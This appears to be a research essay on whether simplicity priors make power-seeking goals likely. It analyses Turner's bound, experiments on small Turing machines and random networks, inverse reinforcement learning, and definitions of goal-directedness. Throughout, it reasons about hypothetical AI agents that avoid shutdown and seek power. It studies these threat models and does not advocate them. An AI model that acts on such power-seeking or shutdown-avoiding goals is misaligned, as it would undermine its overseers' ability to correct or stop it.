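The post came out of an attempt to calculate how likely training is to give an AI system a catastrophic goal. It concludes that a useful bound would need a machine chosen to match the biases of the training process, and that such a machine is hard to find.

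Both of the machines above are contrived. Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2011) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* that anyone can tailor a language to describe a given object briefly. Dismissing such languages as contrived requires an independent standard of simplicity. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the name "simplicity realism" for the view that different measures all imperfectly track an objective simplicity. He thinks the view may have merit but doesn't want to assume it. He also notes that people often ignore the choice of machine because it only adds a constant to description lengths, and he is unsure when that constant matters. It matters here, since ten bits were enough to move the share from one extreme to the other.

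### Turner's lower bound

Turner's result avoids part of this problem by comparing two classes of rewards on the same machine. Let φ be a permutation of the states that turns rewards favouring a particular non-power-seeking action into rewards that strictly favour power-seeking. In the five-state environment, for an agent that maximises average reward, φ can simply swap Shutdown and A. Write K(φ) for the description length of φ. The bound is

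P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−(K(φ) + O(1)) × P(not power-seeking),

where P is the simplicity prior and O(1) stands for a number of extra bits that depends on the machine but not on the reward function. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any reward function R that strictly favours shutdown, and let R′ be the same function with the rewards of Shutdown and A swapped. By the orbit argument, R′ strictly favours waiting, and different functions R give different functions R′.
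2. A program for R′ needs a program for R, a program for φ, and a few instructions that apply φ to the state before R assigns its reward. The description of R′ is therefore at most K(φ) + O(1) bits longer than that of R.
3. Each extra bit halves the weight, so R′ has at least 2^−(K(φ) + O(1)) times the weight of R. Adding this up over every R gives the bound.

The guarantee is small. If the extra length is 15 bits, the factor is 1/32,768, so if half of the prior favours shutdown, the bound guarantees that at least 0.0015 per cent of the prior favours waiting.

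### Ofer's objection

Turner first presented the extra length as the same constant for every environment. Shah relied on a similar idea in a forum discussion when he suggested that for every reward function that doesn't lead to power-seeking, there are N others that do, each longer by only a small constant.

Ofer replied that a program needs about log₂ N bits to specify which of the N permutations to use. This reduces each function's weight to 1/N of what it would otherwise be, so together the N functions weigh no more than one function without the extra bits. Shah agreed and added a log N term to his estimate.

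Ofer then objected to the "small constant". Turner's sketch finds φ by trying every permutation and checking each one against the environment's transitions. The program has to contain those transitions, so its length has no upper limit across environments. Ofer thought that even a very simple environment would take far more than 100 bits, which would make the factor smaller than 2^−100, or about 10^−30. Shah retracted his original claim.

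Turner published a correction too. His proof had given the program the environment as input without counting the input's length. By that standard, every string would have a very short description, because a short program that copies its input can output any string. He concluded that the bound gets weaker as environments become more complex.

The reduction is smaller in some environments than Ofer's figure suggests, because a program doesn't always have to search for φ. In an environment with a million states, it can name the two states to swap by number, at 20 bits each. This gives a factor of about 2^−40, or one in a trillion, before counting the program's fixed instructions, and the program contains no transitions. But this works only if swapping two states is enough, as it is for an average-reward agent choosing between absorbing states. If φ has to map one whole region onto another, the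 program may need a long list of states.

The objection would also be removed by a prior that let reward programs call the environment without counting its description toward their length, because the search routine would then be short however large the environment was.

### How loose the bound is

Turner expected the bound to be too low by several orders of magnitude. It counts only the power-seeking rewards made by altering a reward for something else, but many power-seeking rewards have short programs of their own. For instance, if programs name states by number, a program that rewards A is about as short as one that rewards Shutdown, so there is no reason to build it by swapping.

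He also noted that many different permutations would work, and he found it implausible that all of them had long descriptions. But by Ofer's point about log₂ N, permutations that a program can identify only by their number in a long list add little weight in total. The permutations can add a lot only if some have short descriptions of their own.

Turner didn't claim that power-seeking rewards have at least as much weight as the alternative, because some machines give rewards for the alternative especially short programs. For example, if the reserved program "1" outputs the shutdown reward, all other rewards together get at most 0.2 per cent of the weight, so waiting can't get more than that. Any proof that covers every machine therefore needs a factor of this kind.

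The bound also doesn't limit the weight of indifferent rewards, because it applies only to the ratio between rewards that favour waiting and rewards that favour shutdown. That ratio can be the same whether indifferent rewards take 1 per cent of the prior or 99.8 per cent. If they take 99 per cent and the factor is 1/32,768, the bound is satisfied even if rewards that favour waiting have only 0.00003 per cent of the prior.

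### A small language for rewards

An invented language makes it possible to calculate exact shares. The probabilities below are an illustration and don't come from any measurement. In this language, a reward expression is one of four things:

- a constant, with probability q
- a test that returns 1 if the agent goes left and 0 otherwise, with probability a
- a test that returns 1 in one of ten states and 0 elsewhere, with probability b, each state being equally likely
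- the sum of two further expressions, with probability 1/4.

The first three probabilities add up to 3/4. The parts of a sum follow the same rules, so an expression can grow to any length, but long ones are rare. This works like a simplicity prior because each choice adds bits to the expression's description. An option with probability 1/4 corresponds to a two-bit instruction, and one with probability 1/16 to a four-bit instruction.

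Let c be the probability that a random expression is constant. It can be a bare constant, which has probability q, or a sum of two constant expressions, which has probability c²/4. Therefore

c = q + c²/4.

Rearranging gives c² − 4c + 4q = 0, and the root between 0 and 1 is

c = 2(1 − √(1 − q)).

| Probability q of a bare constant | Length of the instruction | Share of constant rewards |
|---|---|---|
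| 1/16 | 4 bits | 6.4% |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 26.8% |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 58.6% |

The calculation ignores rare cancellations, such as an expression that sums ten tests, one for each state, and so returns 1 in every state. Shortening one instruction by three bits multiplies the share of constants by nine. A programmer could reasonably choose any of the three versions, and none is as contrived as a machine with a reserved program.

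If q, a and b are all 1/4, the share of rewards that are constant or depend only on the action is given by the same formula, with q + a = 1/2 in place of q. That share is 58.6 per cent, of which constants make up 26.8 points and rewards that depend on the action make up 31.8. All of these rewards are degenerate if the run never ends and left is always available, because "always go left" is then optimal. The bare test for Shutdown has probability 1/4 × 1/10, which adds 2.5 points. Including expressions that amount to the same goal, such as the Shutdown test plus a constant, raises the Shutdown share to 2.9 per cent.

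Degenerate rewards therefore take more than 60 per cent of the weight, but most of that weight is on rewards that don't make the agent prefer shutting down to waiting. Suppose that the ten states are Shutdown and nine other absorbing states, which the agent can reach only by waiting. Suppose also that the agent maximises average reward, and that going left in Shutdown still earns reward. If the expression has no state test, the agent is indifferent between shutting down and waiting. If it has one, the agent prefers waiting nine times out of ten. If it has several, the agent prefers whichever state the expression tests most often.

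Across all the cases, about 36.6 per cent of the weight is on rewards that strictly favour waiting, 3.6 per cent on rewards that strictly favour shutdown, and 59.7 per cent on rewards that favour neither. Of the weight on rewards with a strict preference, about 91 per cent is on those that favour waiting.

Rewards that favour waiting clearly outweigh those that favour shutdown, but this depends on Shutdown being no easier to name than the other nine states. If half of all state tests are for Shutdown and the rest are spread over the other nine states, waiting's share of the total falls to about 19 per cent and shutdown's rises to about 20 per cent. The share of degenerate rewards is large in both cases.

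### Counting the outputs of small Turing machines

Delahaye and Zenil (2011) measured something similar on real, though very small, Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, while switching between internal states. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, they ran every two-symbol machine with up to four states, about 11 billion machines. They started each machine on a blank tape and recorded what it had written if it halted.

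If each symbol in the output is the reward of one state, a string of identical symbols is a constant reward. Machines with one internal state produce only the strings 0 and 1, each half the time. With two internal states, 0 and 1 each make up 32.8 per cent of the outputs and 00 makes up 8.3 per cent. The string 11 must be as common as 00, because the experiment treats the two symbols alike, so constant strings make up at least 82 per cent of the outputs. Most of that figure comes from the strings 0 and 1, which are uninformative because they correspond to an environment with only one state, where every reward over states is constant.

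Longer strings allow a fairer comparison. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) covers all 26.6 trillion machines with five internal states. It uses symmetries to avoid running most of them and runs the rest for at most 500 steps. The machines produced 99,608 different strings. Among the 128 strings of seven symbols, the two constant ones were the most common, followed by strings such as 1111110, where only the symbol at one end differs.

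The frequencies also show that constant strings make up at most about 6 per cent of the eight-symbol outputs, compared with 0.8 per cent (2 of 256) in a plain count. Gauvrit and colleagues used the same data to assign each string a complexity in bits, equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of its frequency. For strings of eight symbols, this ranged from 18.53 to 22.68 and averaged 21.46. The two constant strings together can therefore have a frequency of at most 2 × 2^−18.53. All 256 strings together have a frequency of at least 256 × 2^−21.46, because the average of a set of frequencies can't be lower than the frequency that matches the average complexity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 6 per cent limit.

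The preference for constants in these machines is real but much weaker than the figure of 82 per cent suggests. The finding also covers only one kind of machine. Soler-Toscano and colleagues take the close agreement between the rankings from machines with four and five internal states as evidence that the method is robust, but both experiments use the same type of rule table.

### Constant functions in random neural networks

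Another way to draw a function at random, besides writing a random program, is to give a neural network random weights and check which function it computes. The experiments use Boolean functions, which output 0 or 1 for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 combinations and 2^128 possible functions, only two of which are constant.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested networks with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units each. The functions that came up often all had low complexity, using a measure based on how well a function's list of outputs can be compressed. Each complex function was very rare, although complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

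In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied how many of the 2^n possible strings of n bits get the answer 1 from a network. They began with a perceptron, a network without hidden layers that multiplies each bit by a weight and answers 1 if the total is above zero. They proved that if positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of strings that get the answer 1 takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^−n.

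The result is easy to check for the function that always outputs 0. If any weight is positive, the perceptron outputs 1 when only the corresponding input is on, so all seven weights must be negative. Each weight is negative with probability 1/2, which gives the function a probability of 1/128. A great many functions output 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 input combinations, and their combined probability is also 1/128. The function that always outputs 1 never occurs, because the weighted sum is zero when all the inputs are off.

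Small changes to the network affect the constants' share enormously:

| Network with seven inputs | Share of constant functions |
|---|---|
| Perceptron with inputs of 0 and 1 | 0.8% |
| Perceptron with inputs of −1 and 1 | 0% |
| Perceptron with a random number added to the total, as the spread of that number grows | approaches 100% |
| Network with hidden layers 64 units wide, as the number of layers grows | approaches 100% |

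With inputs of −1 and 1, reversing every input flips the sign of the total, and so the answer, which means exactly half of the answers are 1. When the network adds a random number much larger than the weights, the sign of that number determines every answer. In both cases where the share approaches 100 per cent, it divides equally between the two constant functions. Mingard and colleagues proved that average entropy, which is lowest when all the answers are the same, falls as layers are added to very wide networks, and they found the same tendency in simulations of networks of ordinary width.

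### Why these experiments don't measure goals

None of these percentages is a sound estimate of how many goals are constant. The Turing machines wrote strings on a blank tape, and the networks classified lists of 0s and 1s. No agent in either experiment acted on the results as rewards. One could use a random network's output as a reward function over 128 states, and the constant functions would then be trivial rewards, but nobody has shown that agents get their goals that way.

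The networks were also untrained. Mingard and colleagues present some evidence that trained networks share the biases of random ones, but a trained network also has to fit its data, and a constant function fits only if every correct answer in the data is the same. The frequency of constant functions before training therefore doesn't show how common they would be afterward. A commenter on the post about simplicity priors doubted that such a prior suits learned goals, since a function learned from a massive amount of data may be about as complex as the data.

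The process that produces an agent may also penalise complexity much less than a simplicity prior does. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that already has 2^50 concepts in its model of the world and could adopt any of them as a goal. Pointing to one takes at most about 50 bits on average, however complicated the concept is. If each bit takes one parameter, 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, and Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal would save very little. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 50 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10^15. How much such a difference matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions.

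The experiments support only the more limited claim that random computation can produce constant functions far more often than a plain count would suggest, and that the size of the difference depends heavily on the machine.

### What leaving rewards out does to the percentages

As a hypothetical example, suppose that on some machine 30 per cent of the weight strictly favours power-seeking, 40 per cent is indifferent, and 30 per cent opposes it, including 20 points for shutdown rewards. Whether most simple goals favour power then depends heavily on which rewards one counts.

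| Rewards counted | Favour power | Indifferent | Opposed | Share that favours power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% |
| All except indifferent rewards | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50% |
| All except indifferent and shutdown rewards | 30 | 0 | 10 | 75% |

Dropping the indifferent rewards raises the percentage from 30 to 50 but keeps the one-to-one balance between the other two groups. Reporting 50 per cent therefore doesn't hide any opposition to power-seeking, and a reader who knows that 40 per cent of the weight is indifferent can recover the original figure. The main risk is that people will mistake the 50 per cent for a prediction about all agents with simple goals, when it concerns only agents whose goals give them a preference.

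Dropping the shutdown rewards is different because it changes the ratio of weight for power-seeking to weight against it from 1:1 to 3:1. It removes two-thirds of the weight against power-seeking and none of the weight in favour. In this example, most simple goals favour power only if shutdown rewards are excluded, so the claim depends on having a good reason to exclude them.

Rewards for a fixed action can raise or lower the figure, since they favour shutdown or waiting depending on where the action leads. If 10 of the 30 points in favour of power-seeking come from a reward for going right, also dropping that reward would lower the share from 75 to 67 per cent. Anyone who excludes degenerate rewards because a very short policy satisfies them must also exclude fixed-action rewards, including those that support the claim.

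Even after the indifferent rewards are removed, Turner's bound, with a factor of 1/32,768, guarantees only that about 0.003 per cent of the remaining weight favours power. In the version of the small language where Shutdown is no easier to name than its rivals, rewards that strictly favour waiting have 36.6 per cent of the total weight and 91 per cent of the weight with a strict preference. Dropping the bare Shutdown test raises the 91 per cent to 97 per cent. Dropping every reward that strictly favours shutdown would raise it to 100 per cent, but the same would happen in any language where some reward strictly favours waiting.

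## How inverse reinforcement learning deals with the same rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. For example, a researcher might use recordings of human drivers to estimate how much the drivers care about avoiding pedestrians compared with obeying stop signs. The zero reward is a problem here because it makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does.

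Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the first papers on the subject. In their simplest case, the researcher knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy π, which is optimal for an unknown reward over states. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Then π is optimal exactly when

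Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

The zero reward satisfies the condition because both terms are always 0. Any other constant also satisfies it in an endless run, so removing the zero reward alone wouldn't solve the problem. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes a case in which only the zero reward fits the observed policy. Strictly speaking, that case can't arise, because nonzero constants always fit too.

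### Preferring a wide margin

Ng and Russell's solution is to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy clearly better than its rivals. They look for the reward function that maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, π(s)) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|.

The first sum is the total of the margins by which the observed action beats the next best one. The second is a penalty that favours small rewards in few states, and the researcher chooses its strength λ. Each reward also has a maximum size, since otherwise multiplying all the rewards by a large number could make the margins arbitrarily wide.

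Suppose that an agent in the five-state environment waits and then goes to A. At γ = 0.9 the margins add up to

17.1 × R(A) + 0.9 × R(Fork) − 9 × R(Shutdown) − 9 × R(B).

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the criterion selects:

| Penalty λ | Shutdown | Fork | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.9 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| between 0.9 and 9 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| between 9 and 17.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
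| above 17.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Start gets 0 in every row. A moderately strong penalty gives the natural answer, that the agent wants to be in A. If the penalty is too strong, the result is the zero reward again.

In their abstract, Ng and Russell call the criterion one of "some natural heuristics" for removing degeneracy, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reports that they expected other useful heuristics to exist. Komanduru and Honorio describe the wide margin and the penalty as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. The margin is still sensible, because researchers often want to give the inferred reward to a machine so that it can learn the task, and a machine can't learn anything from a reward that ranks all policies equally.

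The criterion can select shutdown rewards. If the observed policy is "always go left" and λ is between 0.9 and 9, it selects a reward of 1 in Shutdown and −1 in B. A goal of shutting down explains the observed behavior well because the agent shut itself down.

A later approach assumes that agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Under this assumption, an agent with zero reward would choose at random, so its behaviour can be evidence against the zero reward. For example, an agent choosing at random between left and right has about a one in a million chance of going left twenty times in a row. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that some ambiguity remains, because behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that observing the agent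 in several environments can reduce the ambiguity further.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These methods assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. But people make systematic mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) therefore treats the process that turns reward into behaviour as a second unknown. It calls this process a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

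Without further assumptions, the reward function R can't be inferred from the person's policy π, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. They compare this result to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

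The mistake could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to an observer who wants to act on the person's behalf. Whatever the observer does, under some reward that fits the evidence, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual response to results of this kind is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise it using the description length of the pair, and show that three degenerate pairs are always close to the shortest. For a person whose policy is "always go left", they are:

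| Planner | Reward | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent: returns "always go left" whatever the reward | 0 for everything | none |
| greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for left, 0 for right | none |
| anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for left, 0 for right | 1 per step |

Replacing "left" with "whatever π does" gives the corresponding pairs for any other policy π. The greedy planner's reward is then Shah's construction, which is a fixed-action reward when the policy always chooses left.

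The proof that these pairs are short has three steps:

1. Take the shortest pair that fits π. A program can compute π from it by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra instructions.
2. A program for π needs only a few more instructions to become any of the three pairs. For the indifferent pair, for example, they ignore the reward and set it to 0.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is the cost of these instructions in the chosen language.

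The result assumes a "reasonable" language, in which c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it can fail in a contrived language, such as one in which the shortest program outputs the true pair.

Even a small c matters under a simplicity prior. If c is 20 bits, the shortest pair could have about a million times the weight of each degenerate pair. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true one.

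If a pair (p, R) fits, so does a pair with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two reversals cancel out and add only a few instructions, so the two pairs are almost equally simple, even though a machine that maximized −R would do the opposite of what the person wants. The true pair is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, because reversing the signs again turns the second pair back into the first.

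### Why a plausible split might be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any split people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and give three mostly informal reasons:

- **Human error is intricate.** In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of the planner has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
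- **Judgements about rationality vary.** Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people change their assessments of their own values when questions come in a different order. A particular split therefore includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.
- **Nobody has found a simple method.** Philosophers and economists have studied rationality for a very long time without agreeing on one.

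If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observations can't supply these assumptions. Since people often agree about each other's preferences, they must already share some normative assumptions.

The paper illustrates one possible assumption with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what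 the program's variables stood for. That is much harder to establish for a human brain.

Data can also supply the missing assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a model to infer rewards from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider changing the definition of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann call proposals of this last kind ad hoc, and say that most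 of those they had heard came from a desire to avoid the result rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

In a later forum discussion, Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to rule out the three pairs. But almost equally degenerate pairs would take their place, and anyone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right pair by hand.

### The reply that Occam's razor may be enough

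A critic replied on the forum that the true pair might be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. The shortest program for π would then apply the true planner to the true reward. Each degenerate pair contains a program for π, so it would contain the true pair plus some extra instructions. Occam's razor would therefore select the true pair, and the theorem would still hold.

The critic thought none of the three reasons ruled this out. The true pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate equally complicated behaviour. It can also contain information that π doesn't determine, as every program for π does. The lack of a simple method proves little, because physicists haven't found a complete theory either.

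The critic also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, which can also be paired in degenerate ways. The universe could begin as an empty void with a law listing everything that happens, or the initial conditions could contain the whole of history and the laws could do nothing. Yet few people conclude from these possibilities that Occam's razor fails in physics.

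A commenter answered that predicting behaviour is different from splitting it into parts. Occam's razor can find a program that predicts what a person does, but the commenter would be astonished if that program contained a reward the person was trying to maximise. The critic had a similar doubt, because the shortest program might have many parts and people would then have to debate which counted as the reward.

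Armstrong's answer concerned the information in human biases. The degenerate pairs describe biases very simply, since the person either makes no mistakes or loses 1 at every step. The true pair specifies how far the person falls short in almost every situation. For example, the effect of social security numbers on prices counts as a mistake, but paying more for better chocolate does not. He compared the pairs to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first.

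The critic objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because if the true pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, a description of the biases can be derived from that program with almost no added complexity. Armstrong replied that someone would have to show that a simple way to get from behaviour to biases exists, and that the failure to find one is evidence that it doesn't.

The critic seems right that the conjecture remains open. The true pair's length in bits is roughly the length of the shortest program for the behaviour, plus the extra bits needed to get the biases from that program. Nobody has the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so failed attempts to read biases from the behaviour itself are weak evidence about how many extra bits are needed. But the commenter's doubt that the brain contains a separate reward is an independent reason to expect the number to be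 large, because a brain without one has no obvious place to read a reward from. The reversed sign also remains a problem, because an observer who acts on a reward needs its sign to be correct. This differs from physics, where two reversals that cancel out change no predictions.

### When there is no behaviour to explain

An observer who wants to help a particular agent can ignore the zero reward without making the agent worse off. If the agent is indifferent, nothing the observer does can harm it. Giving the zero reward a probability of one half halves the expected return of every plan, so the best plan stays the same. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that people attribute preferences in this sense in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict behaviour better.

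A theorist who asks how many simple goals favour power wants a prediction, and leaving out indifferent agents changes it, so the observer's reason for ignoring them doesn't apply. The theorist also has no policy π, so can't calculate a margin from one. One could instead score each reward by how strongly it favours its own best action, which would give constants a score of 0. But this would need a new justification, and it wouldn't penalise shutdown rewards. In the five-state environment at γ = 0.9, the reward for Shutdown favours its best first action by 9, while the reward for A favours its own by only 8.1.

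Assuming that agents are rational doesn't exclude these rewards either. It rules out the anti-greedy planner, but an agent that always goes left is perfectly rational if its reward is 1 for going left and the run never ends. An agent with a zero reward is rational whatever it does, even if it breaks ties by following π.

Once an unknown agent acts, its behaviour provides evidence about its goal. In the earlier hypothetical example, 30 per cent of the simplicity weight was on goals that favour power-seeking, 40 per cent on indifferent goals and 30 per cent on opposed goals. Suppose that indifferent agents choose at random between waiting and shutting down, and that opposed agents always shut down. After an agent waits once, the probability that its goal favours power rises to 60 per cent and the probability that it is indifferent stays at 40 per cent. After it has waited at ten separate choices,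 the probability of indifference is about 0.1 per cent. If indifferent agents instead repeat their previous action, and that happens to be waiting, the probability of indifference rises to 57 per cent after the first choice and stays there.

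## Ruling them out by what counts as a goal

A theorist with no behaviour to observe could still exclude degenerate rewards by arguing that they aren't goals in the relevant sense. The exclusion is principled if the reason for it doesn't mention power and applies to every reward alike. Excluding a reward because it gives the agent no reason to gain options is unprincipled, since this makes the claim that most goals favour power true by definition. It is also unprincipled to exclude the reward for going left but keep the reward for going right if the only difference is that left leads to Shutdown.

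Forum discussions and papers suggest four requirements that might be better at ruling out these reward functions. A goal might have to rank policies, concern outcomes, shorten the description of what the agent does, or be hard to achieve by accident.

### A goal must rank some policies above others

Only trivial rewards fail this requirement. Ordinary speech supports it, since we say that someone equally happy with any film has no preference among films. Knowing that she will choose a film she likes best doesn't help anyone guess which one.

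A forum post on when utility functions constrain behaviour argues more generally that calling something a utility maximiser predicts nothing unless the available actions change how much utility the agent can expect to get. The post adds that almost any natural class of utility functions includes one that values all results equally, which theorists must deliberately exclude. A commenter thought this deliberate exclusion unnecessary, because under such a function the agent's available utility never changes. If the commenter is right, excluding constant functions isn't ad hoc, because they fail a general condition that all utility functions must meet.

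But this reason shows only that a constant goal is useless for prediction, not that agents never have one. The requirement is therefore acceptable only if the claim about power is explicitly about agents with preferences.

The requirement also can't remove a fixed list of functions from a simplicity prior, because the same function can pass or fail depending on γ. The earlier reward function, which gives 1 in A and B and 0.9 in Shutdown, fails at γ = 0.9 and passes at γ = 0.95. The size of a difference in reward doesn't matter, so a function that gives 1 in every state except one, where it gives 0.999999, also passes if the agent can choose whether to visit that state.

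### A goal must concern outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a precise version of this requirement in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. She starts with what she calls an instrumental state, which specifies the probabilities of the environment's responses to anything the agent might do from now on. Two situations count as the same instrumental state if no experiment could tell them apart.

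An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and the reward for a probabilistic mixture of two states must be the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a function meets these conditions exactly when the agent can carry out some test that is certain to end eventually and whose average result equals the reward.

The agent doesn't have to see its reward all the time. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants paperclips inside a closed box and shapes the metal by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. The agent can check its methods occasionally, but it has to leave the shutter closed to keep any paperclips. Its goal still concerns the state of the box when it can't see inside.

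A reward for going left fails this requirement in the five-state environment. Before the agent moves, the state is the same whichever action it is about to take, and in Shutdown the state afterwards doesn't show which move it made. Kosoy also defines semi-instrumental rewards, which can also depend on the agent's history. She notes that any policy is optimal for some reward of this kind, as in Shah's construction, so these rewards can't separate intelligent from unintelligent behaviour without further assumptions. She argues that purely instrumental rewards are a better model of goal-directedness because they depend only on the state of the environment.

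One objection is that an action can become an outcome if something records it. Suppose a counter on the wall shows how often the agent has pressed a button. A reward for a rising count is instrumental, but the agent behaves much as it would if rewarded for pressing the button. Whether the goal passes the test then depends on whether someone installed the counter.

The requirement also excludes some human goals. In a forum debate about utility theory, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that many people have fairly deontological goals, meaning goals about which actions are right rather than their consequences. For example, someone who has resolved never to lie cares about what she says even if nobody ever finds out, and it would be strange to deny that she has a goal.

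Neither of the other two rewards is ruled out here. A constant function is continuous and gives mixtures the right average, so it counts as an instrumental reward. For shutdown, Kosoy considers representing an agent's death by a special observation that the agent always receives after dying and never before. Death is then a single instrumental state with a fixed reward, which can be arbitrarily high.

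Kosoy sees a different problem with this representation. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its body to save someone. If every death is the same state, the robot's reward after death can't depend on whether the person survived. The definition therefore more easily allows an agent that wants shutdown for its own sake than one that sacrifices itself for someone else.

*Discovering Agents* offers a related test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Suppose someone swaps the effects of left and right at Start. An agent rewarded for Shutdown now goes right, while one rewarded for going left still goes left if the run never ends. But the button-pressing machine described earlier does adapt, even though its reward is for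 a fixed action. It makes a repair only when its button is likely to break.

### A goal must shorten the description of behaviour

Suppose an agent passes 500 junctions on its way to Shutdown, each with two exits, and the correct exits follow no pattern. Listing its choices takes about 500 bits. Someone with a map could work out the same choices from "take the quickest route to Shutdown". If the reward takes 30 bits and a route-finding program takes 200, describing the choices by the goal saves 270 bits. But if Shutdown is only one step away, one bit is enough to specify the agent's exit, and mentioning a goal makes the description longer.

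The constant and fixed-action rewards fail to count as goals in any endless run where the rewarded action is always available, because they don't shorten the description of the agent's behaviour. "The agent maximises a reward for going left" is longer than "the agent goes left". A constant reward rules out no behaviour, so one has to state the goal and then still describe everything the agent does.

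A short description isn't enough to make a behaviour goal-directed. A forum post suggested that goal-directed policies are simple compared with a table of randomly chosen actions. A reviewer agreed that simplicity was one aspect of goal-directedness, but pointed out that always choosing action A is extremely simple and that he wouldn't call it goal-directed.

This requirement was central to the debate with Ngo. Like Shah, he argued that utility theory rules out no behaviour if utility functions can assign values to whole histories. Another commenter answered that Ngo should use a simplicity prior. Assuming that agents have simple goals and beliefs gives very different predictions from assuming that they have simple policies. With a simplicity prior on goals and beliefs, the claim becomes that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways that simple utility functions explain.

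The commenter doubted that the usual arguments for utility maximisation support that claim and wasn't sure what would, but suggested it might be possible to add simplicity assumptions to those arguments. The commenter also conceded that simple policies are a good first approximation for many agents, and that simple goals are useful mainly where this approximation is poor, such as when people have time to think about an unusual situation.

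A simplicity prior only partly answers Ngo, because some of the goals it gives the most weight are constant reward functions, which predict nothing. The prior gives less weight to contrived goals with long programs, but it can't exclude an empty goal with a short program. The commenter's answer also needs the requirement that a goal rank policies.

Measuring how much a goal shortens the description also has a technical problem. The saving of 270 bits was calculated without counting the length of the map. If the map is counted, then the map, the reward and the route-finding program together are a program for the agent's behaviour. The shortest description of the behaviour can't be longer than that program, so ascribing a goal never shortens it.

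Kosoy ran into this problem when she first tried to define goal-directed intelligence. Her initial solution counted computing time as well as program length in the measure of complexity, so that searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. She also changed the comparison, requiring every policy that does as well as the agent's to be much more complex than the agent's goal and beliefs, so that the agent must have done some difficult computation.

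### Few policies may do as well as the best

If half of all policies achieve a goal, achieving it is weak evidence that anyone was trying. A simple score for a reward is

−log₂(the share of policies that do as well as the best).

Each halving of the share adds one bit.

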